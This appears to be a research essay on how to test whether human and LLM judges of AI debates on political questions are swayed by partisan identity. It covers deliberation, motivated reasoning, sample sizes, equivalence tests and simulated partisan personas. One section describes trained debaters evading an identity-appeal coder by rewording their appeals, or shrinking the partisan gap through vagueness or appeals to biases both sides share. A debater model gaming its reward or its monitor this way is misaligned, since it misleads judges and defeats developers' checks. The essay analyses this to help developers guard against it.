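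Briefing papers can bias the result just as easily by what they leave out. An advisory committee and experts with opposing views vetted the papers, and participants could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Participants' views moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so the papers had no uniform slant. But each set of papers could have had its own slant, and Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position on all five polarised immigration proposals. Researchers studying AI debates could have two teams from opposite political camps write separate briefings, and give each briefing to half of the discussion groups.

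The most developed objection concerns group pressure. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* describes group polarisation, in which people who discuss an issue become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two reasons for it: like-minded people mostly hear arguments for one side, and they adjust their views to fit in with the group. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues list polarisation as one of three possible distortions, along with homogenisation, in which members' views become more alike, and domination, in which the group moves towards the views of its more advantaged members.

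Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people at random, covering both sides' arguments, never asking for a show of hands and collecting final answers in a confidential questionnaire. The narrowing between the parties suggests that the design prevents Sunstein's kind of polarisation. The narrowing is weaker evidence against homogenisation, since people who give way to each other also end up closer together. Random assignment makes it possible to test for homogenisation too. If right-leaning people who happened to join groups with more left-leaning members ended up further left, and the groups had heard similar arguments, then the make-up of the group was affecting their judgments.

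Independent teams have had little chance to test whether the effects depend on the people running the events. In Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, a journalist who attended a later event describes the deliberative poll as "invented, and more or less owned and operated" by Fishkin. Persuasion's article mentions similar results from later projects on climate change and democratic reform. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes two follow-up surveys to a 2024 event for more than 400 young voters, which the same Stanford laboratory also organised.

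### Deliberation where the answer is known

Before using deliberation to check verdicts on values, it makes sense to test whether it makes people more accurate on questions with known answers. The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues provide the most direct test, because their human judges discussed AI debates with each other. As in their other conditions, reading the debate raised accuracy, in this case from 52.0% to 63.0%. The judges then met in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes. Accuracy afterwards was 62.2%, so the discussion did not improve it. When each person instead discussed the debate with two LLMs, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

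Combining private verdicts worked better. Carro and colleagues regrouped the answers people gave straight after the debates and took a vote within each group. Majority voting was right 62.5% of the time on these answers, compared with 43.1% on answers from before the debates. Giving more weight to judges who reported more confidence raised these figures to 65.3% and 45.8%.

Voting can raise accuracy without any discussion. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, the majority is right with probability

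p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Single judges are right 57.6% of the time after a debate, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 61.3% of the time. Before the debate, single judges are right 41.3% of the time, and the majority would do worse, at 37.1%. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the judges share, good or bad, so a shared political leaning would shrink the gain from voting and could reverse it.

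Weighting verdicts by confidence has a similar limit. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those from judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But the topics were obscure scientific ones, and on a familiar political question the most confident judges may be those most loyal to their political side.

The effect discussion can have on a panel is clearer with LLM judges. Carro and colleagues put judges with correct and mistaken assigned beliefs on the same panel, had them discuss a debate for three rounds, and counted how often a judge in the minority changed its answer.

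| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities changed their verdicts more often than mistaken ones. The pattern reversed in the mixed panels, although the difference between panel types was significant only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In uniform three-judge panels that had to reach a consensus, over half of the minority judges switched and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

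The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it's unclear whether the different models or the different personas helped. The judges' beliefs came from instructions, and a model may not stick to an instruction the way a person sticks to a conviction. Still, the results support mixing people with different starting points and not asking them to agree, as deliberative polls do.

Ten minutes of chat among three strangers is not a fair test of long deliberation, because it leaves out the briefing papers, the experts and most of the time. A better test would run for a full weekend on factual questions that divide the parties but have a settled answer. The survey that Carter and McKenna cite suggests two, nuclear waste and global warming, since each side tended to miss the scientific consensus on one of them. If each side moved towards the right answer on the question it had tended to get wrong,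 that would be some reason to trust deliberation on questions without a settled answer.

### More research and more confidence

Extra time and information can also reinforce a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 difficult two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers told them that such answers were usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research on each question, participants gave a final estimate.

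Participants grew more confident in the AI's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. They moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones, so they weren't simply accepting everything. But they ended up right on about 74% of questions, while the AI was right on 75%, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer without research.

Their written explanations suggest why. Many people looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took that as support for its answer. One person wrote about a question the AI had got wrong, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." On a technical subject, a beginner may find no objection either because there is none or because they don't know where to look.

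Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that the same AI had written to help them check its answer. The lists did not help, and this group was right 73% of the time. When the AI's answer was wrong, subject experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a beginner to the right answer.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time after an ordinary conversation with the model, which scored 75% alone. A second group, who also read an AI argument for each option, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The second group's setup resembles a one-turn debate, and the result gives little sign that judges can outperform the system they are supposed to check.

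These participants worked alone and started from an answer they had been told to expect to be correct. Deliberators would have opposing experts and other people to raise objections they missed. The results do support keeping the quick verdict from deliberators, because people who know which side won may spend the weekend finding reasons to agree with it. The results are also a reason not to let one of the debaters' models write the briefing papers.

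### Whether reflective people are more partisan

Using deliberation as a standard assumes that careful thought weakens the pull of group loyalty, but a 2013 experiment by Kahan suggests that it can do the opposite. He gave Americans a short test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it. He then told some of them that people who accept climate change do better on the test, told others that sceptics do better, and asked whether the test was a valid measure of open-mindedness. Both liberals and conservatives rated the test more highly when its results favoured their side, and the effect was strongest among those who had scored highest. Kahan argues that reflective people use their skill to defend their group's position.

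Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, dispute that reading. Party identity usually goes with prior beliefs about the facts, and reflective people may rely on those beliefs more heavily. A regression can separate the two accounts if it includes both:

rating = a + b × identity + c × prior + d × (identity × reflection) + e × (prior × reflection)

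The rating measures how convincing a person finds a piece of evidence. Identity and prior measure how well the evidence suits the person's group and their earlier beliefs. If reflection strengthens loyalty, d should be positive. If it only makes people apply their prior beliefs more firmly, e should be positive and d close to zero. Leaving out the two terms containing the prior will probably produce a positive d in either case, because identity and prior beliefs are correlated.

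When Tappin and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs, political identity still affected how people reasoned, but they found no evidence that it affected reflective people more. They did find fairly consistent evidence that reflective people relied more on their prior beliefs. These findings weaken the claim that reflective people are the most partisan, but they don't support the assumption that thinking harder eliminates partisanship, since identity affected reflective people too. Some of their prior beliefs may also have come from their party.

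Both sides of this dispute compare people who tend to reflect with people who don't, rather than giving the same person more time. America in One Room changed people's time, their information and the people they talked with all at once, and the parties mostly moved closer together. Fishkin and his 2021 co-authors expected this, citing the psychologist Ziva Kunda's finding that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgments to others. Tappin and McKay's experiments partly fit this explanation, since information weakened the influence of party cues but effort alone did not.

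Researchers could separate the effects of extra time and discussion on AI debate verdicts by first recording judges' prior beliefs and reflection scores, then giving some judges an extra hour alone with the transcript and others an hour of discussion in politically mixed groups. If the partisan gap narrowed only after discussion, telling judges to take longer would not bring their verdicts closer to considered judgments.

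## Sample size, null results and errors the tests share

Several of these tests compare the sizes of two differences, which takes many more judges than measuring a single difference. In the cue-removal example, 200 judges from each side read each version, and the partisan gap was 28 points on the control rewrite and 18 on the cue-stripped transcript.

### The sample size for the cue-removal test

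The fall in the gap is an interaction between the judge's politics and the version of the transcript. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the variance of an interaction as the sum of four terms, one for each group. Each term is the variance of that group's answers divided by its size. When judges can only pick A or B, the variance of a group's answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group who pick A.

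| Group (invented data) | Pick A | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, control rewrite | 69% | 0.214 |
| Right-leaning, control rewrite | 41% | 0.242 |
| Left-leaning, cue-stripped | 64% | 0.230 |
| Right-leaning, cue-stripped | 46% | 0.248 |

The last column adds up to about 0.935. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.068, or 6.8 points. If the cues made no difference, chance would still produce a change of 10 points or more in either direction about one time in seven.

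Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error, so the number of judges in each group is

n = 0.935 × (2.8 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 730

The total is roughly 2,900 judges, or 4,400 if the researchers also test the original transcript. Detecting a true fall of 5 points would take four times as many.

A study with 200 judges per group would detect the 10-point fall only about 31% of the time. When it did, it would overestimate the fall, because only estimates above 13.4 points would be statistically significant, and those would average about 18 points.

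In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable default, detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many people. In the cue-removal example, the average gap across both versions is 23 points with a standard error of 3.4, so a study with 800 judges would almost certainly detect the gap but would probably fail to detect that it shrank when the cues were removed.

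Uneven groups increase the standard error. If 600 of the 800 judges leaned left and 200 leaned right, it would rise from 6.8 to 8.0 points.

AI debate studies with human judges have been much smaller than 2,900. Rahman and colleagues had 448 debate sessions from 51 people, Liu and colleagues had 369 judges who read one debate each, and Carro and colleagues spread 507 judges over five experiments in 2026. None of these studies set out to measure a change in a partisan gap, and their data could not settle the question.

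A large enough study is affordable. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for about 15 minutes, and at that rate 2,900 judges would cost about $13,000 before fees. Researchers could also recruit fewer people and give each of them several debates, some with the cues removed and some without. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study averaged 8.8 debates each, and at that rate about 330 judges would supply 2,900 verdicts. Either way, the judges should read many different debates, because a precise result from one transcript might not hold for another.

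### What a non-significant result means

Suppose the study with 800 judges finds that the gap fell by 4 points (p = 0.56), with a 95% confidence interval from a 9-point rise to a 17-point fall. This result doesn't show that the cues made no difference, because the interval includes the 10-point fall the researchers were looking for.

Equivalence testing checks whether an effect is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, set out the usual procedure for psychologists, called two one-sided tests:

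1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest change in the gap that would matter, such as 5 points in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more.
3. Test whether they rule out a rise of 5 points or more.
4. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, conclude that any change is too small to matter.

The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. With 200 judges a group, that interval is 22 points wide, so it cannot fit within that 10-point range. Even if the true change were zero, the researchers would need about 3,100 judges a group, or 12,500 in all, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

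Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that no universal rule sets the limits, so researchers should justify them by the consequences of the result. For AI debate, one consequence is a change in the training reward. If both sides move equally, a 5-point change in the gap changes the reward from a one-sided panel by 0.025, and a developer could check whether a difference that small affects training.

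In the COVID-19 debates, the odds ratio between mainstream and sceptical judges was 1.10, with a 90% interval of about 0.76 to 1.59, calculated from the 95% interval that Rahman and colleagues report. A researcher could call the groups equivalent only by treating 69% and 78% accuracy as practically the same.

In the same study, debate's advantage over consultancy was significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptics. The direct test of the difference between the two groups gave p = 0.13, so the study does not establish that debate helps mainstream judges more. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against the common mistake of inferring such a difference because one effect passes the significance threshold and another misses it.

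Liu and colleagues handled a similar result more carefully. Their test for differences among the four rhetorical techniques gave p = 0.956. They called this inconclusive rather than evidence that the techniques work equally well, because the interval for each technique was more than 20 points wide.

Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* that some true effect nearly always exists, and that researchers generally need to find only its direction and size. On that view, no experiment could show that identity has no effect on verdicts. An equivalence test could show that the effect is small, but only for the cues or questions the researchers varied.

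### Errors that none of the tests detects

Left-leaning and right-leaning judges may share a bias. For example, if Americans of both parties underestimate how well people in a mental-health crisis can say what help they need, both groups of judges would undervalue the same argument by the same amount. This would not change the partisan gap or the results of mirroring the question or removing party names. Long deliberation might correct the bias, but only if an expert or a participant raised the point.

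A likely example is that judges in the detective study tended to pick the side that spoke first. If speaking order affects people of all political views equally, comparing the left with the right would not reveal the effect.

LLM judges may also share a political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American voters on 46 survey questions and placed every model on the Democratic side. If a developer builds left-wing and right-wing judge personas on one model, both may have that model's lean. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that diverse juries may limit the damage from systematic errors, but a panel whose members differ only in politics would not help with errors unrelated to politics.

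A verdict can also be wrong for reasons other than political identity. The detective judges had no political stake in who was guilty and could earn a bonus for the right answer, yet they were right only about half the time. On a policy question, a judge might misread a cost of $4 million as $40 million and vote against the plan whichever party proposed it, and that verdict would pass every test of identity.

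Some questions can't be tested by swapping the parties. A researcher can ask whether to count disputed ballots from a Democratic or a Republican district, but whether Democrats govern better than Republicans is a question about the parties themselves, so swapping them changes the question. Researchers could write a debate in which Republicans defend abortion rights and Democrats oppose them, but most American judges would find it unbelievable. It would also be unclear which of a judge's values to hold constant, since for many people abortion is part of why they belong to their party. Researchers should report such questions as untestable rather than count them as passed.

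### Whom the results describe

Most of the studies sort people by party or ideology, which is a rough measure of how much a political group matters to them. The survey in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) uses a standard American wording, asking whether people usually think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. It then asks partisans whether they identify strongly with their party, and independents which party they feel closer to. Someone who reluctantly picks "closer to the Republican Party" may end up in the same group as a lifelong activist.

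Assigning judges to a party they feel no attachment to makes effects look smaller. If a fifth of the judges in each group feel no such attachment and ignore the cues, a 10-point fall in the gap among the others would appear as 8 points. Detecting the smaller fall would take about 1,150 judges per group instead of 730.

The evidence is also mostly American, including America in One Room and the meta-analysis by Ditto and his co-authors. Rahman and colleagues list their reliance on American judges as a limitation. A country with six sizeable parties has 15 pairs of parties to compare, and a question that divides one pair may not divide another. A partisan gap measured between two camps would miss most of these differences.

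Recent studies find that simulated partisans exaggerate, though they could in principle fill the gaps in the samples. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people who had answered one of three American surveys, then compared the models' answers with the people's.

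| Measure | Simulated public compared with the real one |
|---|---|
| Difference between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 2.2 times as large |
| Share of variation in answers that party explains | 2.5 to 7.6 times as large |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.6 to 4.6 times as large |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.4 to 0.9 times as large |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, though the researchers ran it on only one of the surveys. Telling models to hold mixed views, or giving them life stories, reduced the excess correlations mainly by making the answers less consistent. With one model, personas adjusted in these ways switched sides on an issue 15–18% of the time when asked twice, compared with 8% for real people over ten days. In a delayed-verdict experiment, this inconsistency could be mistaken for changes of mind.

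The personas also overreacted to messages. News-style framing moved real people by about 0.10 standard deviations on the topic it covered, but moved one model's simulated people by 0.64. Because the required sample shrinks with the square of the effect size, a researcher who planned a study from those personas would recruit about one-fortieth of the people needed. Bang and colleagues improved the match by giving each persona a stable level of political interest, its own values and some departures from its party's line, but framing effects were still several times too large. They say simulation cannot replace a survey.

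Other work finds the same tendency. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), models predicting how Democrats and Republicans would answer placed the parties further apart than they really were. People making the same predictions also exaggerated the gap, but less than nearly all the models did. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) finds that a small Llama model usually gave simulated partisans more contact with their own party than real partisans report, which could distort a simulated deliberation.

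### When a test becomes a training target

A developer who trusts these tests may want to train on them, for example by reducing a debater's reward whenever a coder marks an identity appeal. The debater would then learn to avoid the mark, but might still make the appeal in other words. "Progressives have fought for this plan for years" could become "Anyone who marched that summer knows why this matters". The new sentence names no group, so a coder looking for a group to delete would find nothing, but many left-leaning judges would still recognise who it was for. If the researchers added that phrase to the codebook, training would favour another phrase that the codebook didn't cover.

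No study appears to have tested whether debaters learn to exploit judges in political debates. The existing evidence of such learning comes from maths problems, and Carro and colleagues describe preventing this exploitation as an open challenge. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, so their study can't show which tricks debaters would learn through training.

Rewarding debaters for a small partisan gap could do a different kind of harm. A debater could shrink the gap by being so vague that judges on both sides guess. It could also appeal to a belief both sides share, such as that their own country does things better than others. Training would then favour shared biases, which comparing left with right cannot reveal.

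Developers can reduce these problems by keeping some tests out of the reward and using new coders, questions and judges for each check. They also have to limit how often they retrain and test again. If a biased model has a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, and a developer trains 20 biased models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. It would be a warning sign if coders found fewer identity appeals as training went on, but tailored arguments still won as many extra verdicts as before.

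### Patterns of results and what could explain them

Running several tests on the same debates rules out more explanations than any one test, but most patterns still have more than one.

| Pattern of results | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Left and right disagree, and the gap is the same before and after the debate | Different values, different prior beliefs, or loyalty on both occasions |
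| Verdicts change when the question favours the other party, and the gap shrinks when party cues are removed | Loyalty, or sincere use of the party as a clue to facts and reliability |
| Verdicts change when the question favours the other party, but removing cues makes no difference | The topic reveals the party, judges expect different facts in the two versions, or the cue-removal test had too few judges |
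| The gap is similar whichever party benefits | Different values, beliefs absorbed from a party long ago, or too few judges to detect a double standard |
| There is no gap and no double standard | Good shared reasons, a shared bias, guessing, or effects that cancel out |
| Debaters change their arguments for different judge personas, but verdicts stay the same | Both debaters tailor equally well, the judges had already decided, or the changes don't persuade |
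| Randomly inserted identity appeals win verdicts, but judges cite only evidence | Judges don't notice the influence, won't admit it, or treat the group's support as evidence |
| The debate's effect fades within a month, but the gap remains | Forgetting, outside news, a return to sincere prior beliefs, or renewed partisan pressure |
| The gap narrows after long deliberation | New information, reflection, pressure from the group, or briefing papers without party labels |
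| Coded identity appeals become rarer during training, but the gap stays the same | Appeals that the codebook misses, or a gap that came from values all along |
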